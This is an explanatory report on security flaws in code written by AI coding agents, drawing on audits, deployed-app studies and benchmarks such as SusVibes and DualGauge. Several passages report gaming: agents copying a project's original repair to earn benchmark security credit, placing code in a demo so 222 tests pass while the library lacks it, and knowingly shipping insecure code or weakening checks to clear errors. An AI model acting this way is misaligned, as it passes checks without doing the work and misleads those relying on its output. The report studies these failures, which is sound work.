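These audits have encouraged the idea that agents now handle the easy parts of security and leave out the hard ones. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, makes a version of this argument in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*. He says models understand well-documented flaws better, but that those flaws are also simpler and take less context to find and fix. An SQL injection flaw and its fix, for example, are often in a single line. Models still struggle where they need to understand the whole system. To set a rate limit, a developer has to know how much traffic the service should expect, which the code may not show.

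Several findings fit this account. Tenzai found no exploitable SQL injection but repeated authorization failures, and Theori's small applications had few injection flaws. The open WebSocket fits too, because the login code looks correct until someone compares it with the upgrade handler. Local flaws were rare in the new, small applications but not in Theori's large rewrite, which contained 32 of the audit's 35 findings of cross-site scripting and related injection.

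The table compares some of the gaps. The last column is a rough engineering judgement, not a measurement from the studies.

| Missing behaviour | Where auditors found the gap | Did the prompt ask for it? | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login check on the WebSocket | All three games (Help Net Security) | It gave no security guidance | Changes to browser and server code |
| Use of an existing rate limiter | Every codebase in the same audit | It gave no security guidance | A line or two |
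| Refusal of negative order quantities | Four of five shops (SecurityWeek) | No | One line |
| Security headers | All 12 sessions (Ong and Vikati) | No | A few lines |
| Refusal of `.exe` uploads | Two of Claude's three Next.js sessions | Yes | A few lines |
| Separate permissions for each board | One large rewrite (Theori) | Unclear | Checks at many endpoints |

Many of these omissions would have been easy to fix. Difficulty is an especially unlikely explanation for the unconnected limiter, because the agents wrote it but left out the much smaller step of attaching it. Security headers are well documented and require little knowledge of the application, yet neither Tenzai nor Ong and Vikati found them in any build. In all these cases, the application works just as well for an honest user without the protection, and no prompt is known to have asked for it.

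An agent may leave out a security protection because it is hard to build or because nobody asked for it, and these explanations need to be tested separately. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had one coding agent build six applications twice, with prompts that were identical except for an added section of security requirements. The versions built without that section had 51 confirmed flaws, compared with 24 in the versions built with it. Every application had fewer flaws with the section, and none of the remaining flaws were rated high or critical. If the agent had been unable to build the missing protections, asking for them should not have helped this much. However, each version was built only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

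Asking for security in the prompt doesn't prevent every vulnerability. Astra, which sells automated attack testing, gave four app-building platforms the same prompt with specific security requirements. According to Business Today's *Seven million vulnerabilities, 70 countries*, Astra confirmed 137 vulnerabilities in the four applications, and five types of flaw appeared in all of them. In one application, a logged-in user could potentially open hundreds of other people's profiles. According to Astra's *The Security Cost of Vibe Coding*, the company's own testing agents found the vulnerabilities. Astra's count of about 34 per application is far above Andročec's four for the versions with security requirements, but the two studies used different applications and methods, so the gap is weak evidence about the builders.

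In these audits, agents often left out protections that nobody requested, including easy ones, and asking for protections removed many of the flaws. Agents also often failed when a stated rule had to hold across different roles or many parts of an application. Difficulty is a more plausible explanation for those failures than for the missing protections. The audits examined finished code and not the decisions behind it, so none shows that an agent recognised a requirement as hard and decided to leave it out.

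### Commercial interests and newer models

DryRun, Tenzai, Theori and Astra all sell products that find the kinds of flaws they reported, so they have a reason to choose tasks likely to expose flaws, count flaws generously and stress what rival tools miss. Their favourable findings, such as the absence of exploitable SQL injection in the applications Tenzai audited, are more credible because they go against that interest.

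DryRun argues that scanners which search for known bad patterns don't detect when a check is absent or unconnected. The claim suits these vendors, but two outside studies support it. Ong and Vikati ran several such scanners on all 12 of their applications and got no findings, even though every application failed some of their own tests. In Andročec's study, only manual testing detected the most severe flaw. So a scan with no findings is poor evidence that an application has the checks it needs.

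None of these audits had people build the same applications, and Theori acknowledges that its data contain no human baseline. The findings therefore show which protections agents leave out, but not whether agents leave them out more often than human developers do.

The newest models named in these whole-application audits are Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both in Theori's audit. Veracode, another security-testing vendor, tested later models in October 2026, but on separate coding tasks. TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol produced secure code in 73% of the tasks, up from the previous best of 68%. The average for all 18 models rose from 56% to 62%, the first clear improvement in more than a year of testing.

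Most of that gain came from cross-site scripting, which Veracode considers the easiest of the tested flaws to fix by recognising a pattern. Progress stalled on log injection, where a model has to follow data through several functions to see that an attacker can write false entries into a program's records. This fits the distinction between local and system-wide flaws. But all four tested flaws involve unsafe code that is present, such as a badly built query or weak encryption, so the results don't show whether newer models are better at connecting a login check to a WebSocket.

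## Deployed applications and individual cases

Researchers commissioned the games and shops in these audits. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) instead studied software that people had put online for their own purposes. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, they searched GitHub for applications written almost entirely by agents and audited 200 of them. "Vibe coding" means describing an application in ordinary language and leaving an agent to build it.

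### Finding and auditing the applications

Coding agents leave traces in a project. Claude Code keeps its settings in a folder named `.claude`, and Lovable, a platform for building applications by chatting, puts its name in the page's metadata. A search for these traces returned 74,800 repositories, of which 38,078 remained after filtering out tutorials, documentation and very small or very large projects.

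Agents also often sign their commits, the saved changes in a project's history. An application qualified only if an agent had signed the first commit, at least 90% of all commits and at least 90% of the lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, of which 8,695 were web applications. Of those web applications, 984 had a working public address, and the team audited a random 200 of them.

The 90% rule makes agent authorship credible, but it also selects projects that people barely edited. The results are therefore weak evidence about companies where engineers rework an agent's code. A public address also doesn't prove that an application has users.

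Two auditing agents each examined every application under two sets of security instructions, producing 11,150 raw reports. Merging duplicates and removing flaws that AI had not introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another agent traced whether an outsider could reach each flaw and tried to confirm it with a harmless probe, which reduced the number to 1,287. Two of the researchers then reviewed every remaining candidate and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable. This is firmer confirmation than Theori's, which came from reading source code.

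### How common the missing checks were

At least one vulnerability turned up in 182 of the 200 applications (91%), with a median of six per affected application. Deng and colleagues rated 66% of the vulnerabilities critical or high severity.

Broken access control (missing or incomplete authorization) was the largest category, with 339 vulnerabilities (29%) across 64% of the applications. Authentication failures added another 176 (15%) and affected just over half of the applications. Together the two categories made up 43% of all vulnerabilities, and about three-quarters of these were of critical or high severity. However, both categories include checks that exist but don't work, so the share of vulnerabilities with no check at all is probably below 43%.

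In the study, larger applications had more vulnerabilities but fewer per line of code. Those with more than 20,000 lines averaged 12.4 vulnerabilities, compared with 2.1 in those with up to 5,000 lines, while the rate per thousand lines fell from 0.85 in the smallest group to 0.22 in the largest. These figures don't support the idea that vulnerabilities increase faster than code. They also don't settle whether agents become less reliable as software grows, because lines of code are a poor measure of how many places need a check.

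Deng and colleagues didn't compare the 200 applications with ones written by people. They also didn't report whether the 200 applications had test suites or passed them. The study therefore shows that people deploy agent-written software without necessary checks, but not how often a passing suite had reassured them.

### Inferring the cause from the code

Two of the researchers read the code, commit history and comments around each vulnerability and labelled its probable cause. The table paraphrases their eight labels.

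| Probable origin | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent missed a security rule that the request left unsaid | 658 | 55.5% |
| The design aimed at a quick demonstration | 174 | 14.7% |
| The agent applied a protection in some places but not others | 110 | 9.3% |
| A fix for a visible error weakened a security control | 100 | 8.4% |
| Security depended on a step left to the user | 72 | 6.1% |
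| The agent never finished a task it had marked as temporary or deferred | 50 | 4.2% |
| The code relied on something the agent had made up | 13 | 1.1% |
| The instructions themselves were insecure | 9 | 0.8% |

The third row includes unconnected controls like the one in the racing games. In one application, the agent wrote middleware that checks a caller's key and attached it to a new group of routes, but not to 11 older handlers. Applying the same middleware to those handlers fixes the problem.

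In one unfinished task, a login route looked up the user's email address and logged the caller in without checking a password. The code contained a comment to add the password check once the database had a column for passwords. The agent had evidently noted the requirement but never returned to it.

The evidence for the largest group is weaker. The researchers generally had the repository but not the conversation that produced it, so they could not know everything the user had asked for. The two researchers' labels agreed closely, but both researchers could be wrong about a prompt neither had seen. The 55.5% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of missing requirements that were implied rather than stated.

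### Repeating the original tasks

To study causes more directly, the team had agents redo some of the work. They selected 70 vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked for the same feature without mentioning the security requirement. With a short prompt, GPT-5.6-Terra reintroduced the flaw in 54 of 210 runs (26%). The team then changed one thing at a time, such as the model or the prompt's wording, for 1,680 runs in total.

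The flaw returned in 434 of these runs. In 90 of them (21%), the session records show that the agent recognised the risk and still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment instead of a repair. The agent may also have recognised the risk in some of the other 344 runs. A warning gives the user a chance to act, but it is of little use to someone who can't judge how serious the risk is.

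In the baseline runs, the flaw returned most often (13 of 27) in tasks where the original agent had weakened a security control to remove a visible error. The figure is uncertain because there were only nine such tasks, but it fits the idea that agents give up a check to get the software running.

Adding to the prompt that the code should be ready for production cut the overall rate from 26% to 11%, while a detailed technical prompt raised it to 46%. Deng and colleagues concluded from the session records that agents given the detailed prompt followed it more literally and used less of their own judgement about security. Field evidence usually doesn't include the prompt, even though it changed the rate about fourfold here.

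Three identical runs gave different results in 22% of the combinations of task and setup. An open connection in one deployed application may therefore be due to an unlucky run rather than a consistent weakness of the agent.

### A social app with an open live chat

First-hand accounts of single projects can record some of the history missing from a repository. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a social app for music fans, built with Claude Code and already in use by friends. Claude had written more than 25 server routes that required no login, including those for posts, comments, profiles and live chat. Working login middleware already existed, but Claude had not applied it to these routes.

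The app looked finished because its features worked and its test suite was large. Claude had written 154 end-to-end tests, which operate the whole application as a user would. They covered login, logout and redirects for logged-out visitors. A redirect test can pass even if the server would give the page's data to anyone who requested it directly.

Meiklejohn noticed the gap without help from the tests. The repair changed 57 lines on the server and 56 in the browser code. Then a test that fetched a post without logging in began to fail, because the new check made the server refuse the request. An agent whose goal was to keep the suite passing would have had a reason to remove the check.

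The account doesn't include the original request, so it is unclear whether Claude missed a stated requirement or an implied one. Meiklejohn doesn't know why Claude left the middleware off. The developer's account and the project's history are good evidence of what happened in this app, but they can't show how common such omissions are.

### A web framework with 1,700 tests

A gap in a framework can expose every application built on it. In February 2026, the internet company Cloudflare released vinext, a reimplementation of the web framework Next.js. Faulkner says in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that AI wrote almost every line. The AI wrote code and tests for it, Faulkner ran the suite, and the code was ready to merge if the tests passed. The suite had more than 1,700 tests, some copied from Next.js, plus 380 that ran in a browser. Faulkner called vinext experimental, but a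 beta version of a government website was already running on it.

Two companies that sell code auditing soon found places where vinext did not run an application's login check:

- By default, Next.js runs middleware on every route. Pedhapati and Jaiswal, in *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare’s vinext*, found that vinext skipped it on routes beginning with `/api`. An application could therefore send a logged-out visitor to the login page while its data routes answered anyone.
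- Next.js also lets developers put a login check in a function named `proxy`. Sanglé-Ferrière (2026), in *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass*, reports that this worked in vinext during development but that production builds ignored it.

This constructed sketch shows the second fault:

```
PRODUCTION BUILD
look for a check named "default" or "middleware"
if there is one, run it
otherwise, let the request through
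```

The immediate fix was to add "proxy" to the list of names. The last line was a wider problem, because it left the site open whenever vinext failed to find a check. Next.js instead raises an error if the file doesn't contain the expected function, and its suite has a test for this. In the GitHub issue *Systematic audit of Next.js test suite (file-by-file)*, southpolesteve explains why vinext lacked that test. The project had listed its features and found Next.js tests for each one, and other tests already "covered" middleware. southpolesteve proposed going through the Next.js tests one directory at a time instead.

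This case is unusually informative because the intended behaviour was public. Vinext was meant to replace Next.js, so a check that ran in Next.js should also have run in vinext. The issue on the project's tracker confirms that unprotected requests got through, so this finding doesn't depend on the claims of a company that sells audits.

The `proxy` function worked in vinext's development mode, so some of the code already handled it. A protection applied in one place and forgotten in another is therefore a better explanation than Sanglé-Ferrière's suggestion that the model could not have known about the function because Next.js introduced it after most models' training data ended.

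Pedhapati and Jaiswal also found that one user's request could get another user's session when several requests arrived at once. The tests sent requests one at a time, so they could not expose this. Cloudflare's project has since fixed the issues the pair reported.

### A check that broke a working connection

Adding a security check can make working software look broken. SAM's *The WebSocket Needed a Passport*, an undated journal entry published in the name of a bot that manages coding agents, describes such a case. Users of the SAM service chat with agents that work on separate machines, and a proxy routes each connection to the right machine. A security review found that the proxy did not check whether users owned the machines they were trying to reach.

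The first repair required a login cookie on every connection. But the chat's WebSocket authenticated users with a token, so the proxy rejected the connection before it reached the machine that would have checked the token. The agents kept working, but the chat showed them as offline and users could not send follow-up messages.

The chat worked while the ownership check was missing. Within about 12 hours of the repair, someone filed a task saying that a recent change had "fundamentally broken the system". A developer or agent who judged the change only by whether the chat worked would have removed the check.

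SAM describes a second repair that kept the check and accepted either form of proof. A new test confirmed that a valid token let the right user in and that another user's token was rejected. The journal presents the faulty change as the bot's own but gives no separate evidence of who wrote the code. The journal is therefore better evidence of the pressure to leave a check out than of how agents respond to that pressure.

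### Counting published vulnerabilities

Public security advisories provide more cases, but they rarely identify who or what wrote the faulty code. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tries to identify the source by tracing the faulty lines from the commit that fixed a vulnerability back to the one that introduced them. If that earlier commit has an AI tool's signature, the tracker uses a language model to assess whether the commit caused the vulnerability. By 24 March 2026, the tracker had linked 78 entries in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws to AI tools, 43 of them rated critical or high severity.

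A flaw in MyTube let someone who had not logged in gain administrator rights by registering a passkey, a login method that replaces a password. Another flaw was in a chat plugin for the AI assistant OpenClaw. The plugin could restrict access to a list of approved users, but it let everyone in if the list was empty. The tracker attributes both flaws to code written with Claude Code.

The tracker found 78 cases among 46,831 advisories, but that ratio isn't the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused, because the tracker misses agents that leave no signature and vulnerabilities without a public fix. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of the Georgia Tech team calls an earlier count of 74 a lower bound. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely agent-written, but the team could confirm only about 20 cases because most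 traces of AI were gone.

The method may be especially likely to miss omissions because it traces the old lines that a repair changed, and a repair that only adds a missing check may not change any.

OpenClaw had a flaw that closely resembles the open connection in the racing games. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026), versions before 2026.2.2 could skip the device identity check on a WebSocket connection if the caller supplied a token, without confirming that the token was valid. The advisory doesn't establish whether an agent or a person wrote that code, so the flaw can't count as an agent's omission.

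Which flaws get published also depends on where people look. Vinext attracted several audits within weeks because its launch was widely publicised. Vercel, the company behind Next.js and a competitor of Cloudflare, separately found seven vulnerabilities in Vinext, according to a post by its head, rauchg. An obscure application with the same gaps might never be audited. The 91% found by Deng and colleagues is more useful as a rate because they chose their 200 applications at random, though it applies only to public, open-source web applications that show signs of Claude Code or Lovable use.

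## Benchmarks that test function and security separately

Auditors of finished applications can report only the flaws they find, and they often don't know which tests the code passed. Benchmarks avoid both problems by starting from a known weakness. An agent implements a feature, then one test suite checks that the feature works and a second, held-out suite checks that the weakness is absent. For the racing game, the first suite would test logging in and playing a match, and the second would test whether a player can join without a token.

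### What the two scores measure

Researchers usually report the share of tasks where the code passes the functional tests and the share where it passes both the functional and security tests. Subtracting the second share from the first gives the share of tasks where vulnerable code passed the functional tests. Dividing that difference by the first share gives the share of working solutions that are insecure.

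The functional and security tests have to run on the same code, because a server that rejects every request would pass the security tests. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) adds that hidden tests must not be used to write the code or to decide when to stop.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) explains that failing a security test proves there is a vulnerability, while passing covers only the attacks that somebody thought to test. The true share of secure solutions may therefore be lower than the score.

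Early security benchmarks tested models on writing a single short piece of code. SecureAgentBench, from 2025, was among the first to give agents tasks in whole projects. According to a comparison in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), it has 105 C and C++ tasks built from commits that fixed vulnerabilities, and the tasks require 42.5 lines of code on average. The SecureAgentBench paper is now titled SecureVibeBench, and Deng and colleagues cite it under that name.

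### Features that people once got wrong

SusVibes applies the same idea to larger changes in Python projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, describe how they built each task:

1. They found a commit that repaired a vulnerability in an open-source project and also changed the project's tests.
2. They went back to the version just before the repair, where the feature worked but was vulnerable, and had an agent delete the feature.
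3. A second agent wrote a feature request based on the deleted code, without mentioning security.
4. A third agent checked that the request justified everything in the repaired version. If it didn't, the process started again with a larger deletion.
5. They ran both suites on three versions of the project. The version without the feature had to fail both, the vulnerable version had to pass only the functional suite, and the repaired version had to pass both.

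The 186 tasks span 100 projects and were drawn from about 20,000 records of repaired vulnerabilities. People checked every security test and rewrote those that would have rejected a secure solution just because it differed from the original repair.

The team tested four models in three agent programs, with one attempt per task. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working solutions, in 57.0% of tasks (about 106 of the 186). Its solutions were both working and secure in only 11.8% of tasks (about 22), so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. Across all 12 combinations of model and program, the share of tasks with a working and secure solution ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%.

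Every task behind these figures comes from a feature that a person first implemented insecurely, so the original developers would have scored 100% on function and 0% on security. The figures therefore don't show that agents write less secure code than people. The fifth step also keeps only tasks whose functional tests are known to miss the flaw, so the 79.3% applies to features with a known security pitfall and can't serve as an estimate for ordinary work. Agents using FastAPI met nearly all of the more routine requirements that Ong and Vikati stated in their prompts.

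In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks a password in Django, a widely used web framework. The secure version does dummy work when an account has no usable password, so that the response takes about as long as any other. The agent's version returned immediately for those accounts. It gave the right answer, so it passed the functional tests, but an attacker who measured the response times could work out which usernames exist. This is an implied requirement that many competent developers would miss.

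SusVibes covers 79 types of weakness, including missing permission checks, weak encryption and inputs that make a program run forever. Its overall score therefore doesn't measure how often agents leave out permission checks.

The results also give little support to the idea that agents drop security because a task is large. With Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent produced working and secure code for 15.4% of single-file tasks but only 3.0% of tasks that needed more than two files. However, there were only 33 of the larger tasks, and the agent also got far fewer of them working. With Gemini 3 Pro, roughly the same share of working solutions was secure in both groups (35% and 38%). Wu and colleagues had agents write the same feature at three scales and likewise found that the code worked less often on larger tasks but was no less secure.

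### Hints about the weakness

If agents fail these tests only because nobody mentioned security, a hint should help. The prompts in the main SusVibes experiment already included a light reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger hints with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Hint | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| The agent first picks likely weaknesses from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% |
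| The prompt names the type of weakness to avoid | 55.4% | 15.1% |

The stronger hints added only five or six secure solutions across the 186 tasks. Asking the agent to pick likely weaknesses also reduced the number of working solutions by about 13. Some insecure solutions became secure, but some that had been secure stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent concentrated on security and neglected other requirements.

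The gains of 2.7 and 3.3 percentage points are small and uncertain. *Agent Security League* (Compagna, 2026) reports repeated runs on 20 SusVibes tasks and recommends treating scores as uncertain by two to three points.

The types of weakness the agent picked help explain why the hints did so little. It picked about seven per task, though most tasks had only one. Its picks included 56% of the actual weakness types in the solutions that worked but were insecure, and 67% in the secure solutions. The agent therefore often listed the right type but submitted code with that weakness anyway. This is only weak evidence that it understood the risk, since seven guesses will sometimes include the right one by luck.

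The name of a weakness is also a vague instruction. "Improper authorization", for example, doesn't specify which callers an agent should refuse. Andročec's prompts included an explicit section of security requirements, which roughly halved the number of flaws. The SusVibes result is evidence against relying on a general label, but it doesn't count against stating what the software must do.

### Scores in late 2026

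Newer models do better. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, tests these agents on SusVibes tasks and publishes the results. The table combines September 2026 scores from *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) with an older model's score from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The last column is calculated from the unrounded values in the other two.

| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Share of working solutions that were insecure |
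|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 8% | 86% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 20% | 70% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 74% | 32% | 56% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82% | 34% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87% | 37% | 58% |

These scores are not directly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues because Endor Labs started from an earlier release of the benchmark and excluded 21 tasks with overly strict security tests, leaving 179. Endor Labs also tells the agents to follow security best practices.

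The share of working solutions that were insecure fell from 86% in the first row to 58% in the last, a substantial improvement. The difference between the two scores grew slightly, from about 47 to 50 percentage points, because the newer agent completes many more tasks. A user who accepts whatever passes the functional tests would still get a vulnerable solution more often than not on these tasks.

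The functional tests also don't show which solutions are secure. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Haynes (2026) estimates that Fable 5.1's run created about $7,800 worth of human review, because someone would have to read every patch to find the secure ones. Endor Labs has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion follows from the scores.

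Each score is for a model running in a particular agent program. On the company's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 produced working code for 84.9% of tasks in Cursor and 62.6% in Codex, but its secure scores were nearly the same, at 24.0% and 22.4%. Changing the agent program can therefore greatly affect whether the code works while barely affecting its security.

Some agents also earned credit for security by copying the project's original repair, which they found on the web or in the project history supplied with the task. In the most extreme run, Compagna confirmed this in 163 of 200 tasks. Counting those copied repairs raised the secure score from 1.5% to 64%. Endor Labs now restricts access to the history and removes confirmed cases from the scores. It removed 17 for Fable 5.1, 38 for Opus 5 and none for GPT-6 Astra.

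The 21 excluded tasks had the opposite problem, because secure code could fail their tests. In one, the security test required an error message containing "Spaces are not allowed". An agent blocked a wider range of dangerous characters but worded its message differently, so it failed the test. A failed security test proves a vulnerability only if the test accepts every reasonable way of preventing the attack.

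Wu and colleagues ran a more recent check that doesn't depend on Endor Labs or SusVibes. They turned 150 vulnerabilities in seven programming languages into 450 tasks, in each of which the agent had to fill in a function, write a file or rebuild part of a project. The specifications never mention security, and the agents had no network access, so they couldn't look up a repair. The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The best of them, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, produced working and secure code for only 25.1%.

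Like SusVibes, this benchmark uses deliberately difficult tasks. The team preferred vulnerabilities whose fixes changed more files and lines. Some of its members work at Alibaba, which makes one of the tested models, but that model ranked in the middle.

Agents almost never prevented weaknesses that depended on a policy the specification left out. For example, the game's owner decides whether spectators can watch a match without logging in. A low score on such tasks may partly reflect missing information, since a careful engineer might have had to ask about the policy.

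### Omissions, weak defences and new flaws

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied silent failures, meaning code that passes its syntax and functional checks but still has a security weakness. They examined individual solutions by hand to determine whether each lacked a security check, contained one that didn't work, or had a flaw that the agent added.

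Seven agent programs, all running GPT-4o-mini, attempted 150 Python tasks. Unlike the SusVibes requests, these tasks were about security, so it was a stated requirement, at least in outline. Some tasks supplied insecure code and required a secure version, and others named the vulnerability to repair.

Each solution went through four levels of verification:

- **Syntax:** The code parses without errors.
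- **Function:** Its imports work, its structure is correct, and it passes the tests available for the task.
- **Static analysis:** Bandit, a scanner for Python, reports no high-severity problem.
- **Exploitability:** A scoring formula finds few risky patterns, such as outside input in code that also runs system commands. This level estimates the risk without carrying out an attack.

The agents produced 1,030 usable results. Of these, 252 passed the first two levels and failed at least one of the others. Manual review confirmed 170 as silent failures, including 39 in which the agent had partly fixed the problem.

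| Type of failure | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 | 48.2% | The agent renamed some variables but kept a dangerous function call |
| New flaw | 52 | 30.6% | The agent wrote a secret key into the code |
| Inadequate defence | 36 | 21.2% | The agent restricted file paths with a text comparison that an attacker could get around |

In 42 of the 82 omission cases, the agent kept a dangerous call that was already in the code it received. Only 26 cases, or 15% of all confirmed failures, lacked an entire security control or a necessary step to clean up input. Those 26 are the closest matches to the open WebSocket.

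The study probably undercounts such cases, because its last two levels mostly check for dangerous code rather than missing safeguards. A server that accepts every WebSocket connection could pass all four levels and never reach the manual review. The 48.2% is therefore a share of only the failures this process could find.

### A flaw that passed three roles

Four of the seven programs divide the work among several agents with different roles, such as planner, engineer and reviewer. One of their tasks required code that would read a file named by the user. The code also had to prevent path traversal, an attack that uses a name such as `../../secrets.txt` to reach files outside the permitted folder.

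The planner split the task into reading the file and formatting the response. It left out the rule that the file had to be inside the permitted folder. The engineer followed the plan and joined the user's input to the folder's path without resolving where the result pointed. This constructed sketch shows the result:

```
path = permitted_folder + "/" + name_from_user
return the contents of the file at path
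```

The reviewer checked that the function was complete and approved it. The code works with an ordinary file name, so a test using one would not have exposed the problem. Bai and colleagues traced the omission to the planner, because the requirement was already missing from the plan the other two worked from.

This pattern was common among the 115 confirmed failures from programs with several agents. In 31 of them, the plan already lacked the security requirement, and the reviewer didn't catch it. Most of the 115 cases had an active reviewer, which rarely flagged the relevant flaw. But the study doesn't show how often reviewers miss flaws in general, because the confirmed failures exclude flaws that a reviewer caught and the engineer repaired. Omissions made up a similar share of failures whether a program used several agents (47%) or one (51%).

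Different programs often failed in the same way. On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven programs left the same type of weakness, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 failures. All seven used the same model and nearly the same prompts, so the study can't separate the influence of the model from that of the task.

GPT-4o-mini is also a small, old model, and current agents may fail less often or in different ways. The functional checks were only as strong as each task's tests. In one confirmed case, the tests used only harmless input, so code that let an attacker run system commands still passed.

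The 170 failures among 1,030 results, about 17%, also don't give a general failure rate, because the researchers didn't choose all the tasks to be representative. After a first round that covered a broad range of weaknesses, they chose tasks to investigate patterns they had seen or to fill gaps in their categories. The study is more useful for showing how silent failures happen than for estimating how often they do.

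### Defences that stop only some attacks

Partial defences are more prominent in DualGauge, a benchmark of 307 tasks by Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025). The agent builds a program from a written description alone, with no existing project or test suite. The benchmark then runs functional and security tests based on the same description.

When Codex with GPT-5.4 wrote programs in Python, 46.7% passed the functional tests, 50.7% passed the security tests and 24.3% passed both. Of the programs that passed the functional tests, 52% also passed the security tests, barely higher than the rate for all programs. A broken program can pass security tests by doing nothing, which raises the overall rate. Even so, passing the functional tests gave almost no additional reason to think that a program was secure.

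The team also audited 60 failed cases, half from coding agents and half from models that wrote the code in a single response. Nine of the ten failures to control input included a guard, such as a length limit or a list of banned text, that looked reasonable but didn't stop the attack. The audit found the same types of failure in the agents' code.

Without a supplied test suite, the agents wrote their own checks, and these could pass even when a defence was incomplete. Suppose an agent blocks file names that contain `../` and then tests the program with `../secrets.txt`. The program refuses the request, so the agent has no reason to revise the code. An attacker could still reach a system file by requesting `/etc/passwd`, which does not contain `../`. When agents made further changes, they mostly fixed problems with running the program, such as missing imports or servers that failed to start.

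Inadequate defences made up only about a fifth of the failures that Bai and colleagues confirmed. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks and methods differ. DualGauge tries several attacks on each program, which helps expose partial defences, and its nine-in-ten figure covers only ten cases of one kind. Patir and colleagues also limit their conclusions to programs written from a description alone, since an agent in an existing project may have better tests.

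### What a failed security test leaves unexplained

A failed security test shows that an attack works, but not whether the agent overlooked the requirement, misunderstood it or chose to skip it. Session records can help narrow down the cause.

*A.S.E 2.0* (2026) covers 145 tasks based on known vulnerabilities. Two experts marked the existing code that mattered for security in these tasks. Agents looked at the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of their sessions. An agent that never opens the file containing the project's login check can't reuse that check, although it could still write its own.

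In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared sessions in which two models produced working solutions to SusVibes tasks. They checked whether the agent planned for the task's security weakness, wrote code against it or tested for it. Qwen 3.5 35B, the less secure model, was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to plan and test effectively. The researchers conclude that insecure agents are unaware of the hidden requirement and stop once the functional tests pass.

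That is a plausible reading, but the link is fairly weak within a single model. Among GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions, passing the security tests had a correlation of 0.29 with planning for the weakness and 0.20 with testing for it, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation with writing code against the weakness was higher, at 0.47, which is unsurprising because the tests check for such code. Some agents therefore planned for the weakness and still failed, while others passed without a recorded plan.

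Agents also fail when security is their only task. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SecProbe*, planted vulnerabilities in 353 projects and told agents to find and repair them. The best combination of model and agent program succeeded on 28.33% of tasks, where success meant repairing every planted flaw without being told where any of them were. That is harder than adding one known check, but a missing instruction can't explain these failures.

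## Experiments in which agents can see the tests

In most of these benchmarks, the agents could not run the tests that scored their work. Agents on real projects usually have a test suite and are often told to continue until it passes. They could therefore focus on what the suite measures and neglect the rest of the request. The most direct way to find out whether this happens is to give agents the same task with and without the tests.

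### A table library and 222 tests

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) ran this experiment at Microsoft. Two agents had to rebuild a data table, a web page component with sortable, selectable rows and resizable columns, in the web framework Angular. The original is part of Fluent UI, Microsoft's component library, and uses a different framework, React. Both agents used GitHub's Copilot CLI, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5.

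The task file required a library of reusable components and explicitly ruled out a single large demo. The original's source code served as the specification, so there was little doubt about how the table should behave.

The 222 tests operated the table in a browser. A library can't appear on a page by itself, so the tests ran on a demo, a small application that displays the library's table. Agents with access could run the tests, but they saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

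Each agent did the task three times in each of three setups, for 18 runs in all:

- **No access:** The prompt told the agent to check its work against the original and stop when it believed the work was complete.
- **Access with a warning:** The agent could run the tests, but the prompt told it to use them as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Access without the warning:** The prompt dropped the warning and some of the guidance on how to work. It told the agent to stop when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

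| Setup | Model | Tests passed in each run | Runs where the demo bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| No access | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Access with a warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Access with a warning | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Access without the warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Access without the warning | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

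When the agents couldn't see the tests, they delivered real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. When they could, 11 of 12 runs passed 221 or 222 tests. But in seven of the 12, the demo contained the working code for at least one of four functions: selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. A developer who installed the library would get either no code for that function or code that the tests had never run. In the most extreme case, GPT wrote the whole table as one 1,758-line file with no library, and it passed 221 tests.

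The run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them, and it produced a real library. Ma and colleagues conclude that the agent's use of the tests matters, not their availability. That is plausible, but it rests on one run, which was also unusually short at about nine minutes.

### Disabling code to see what runs

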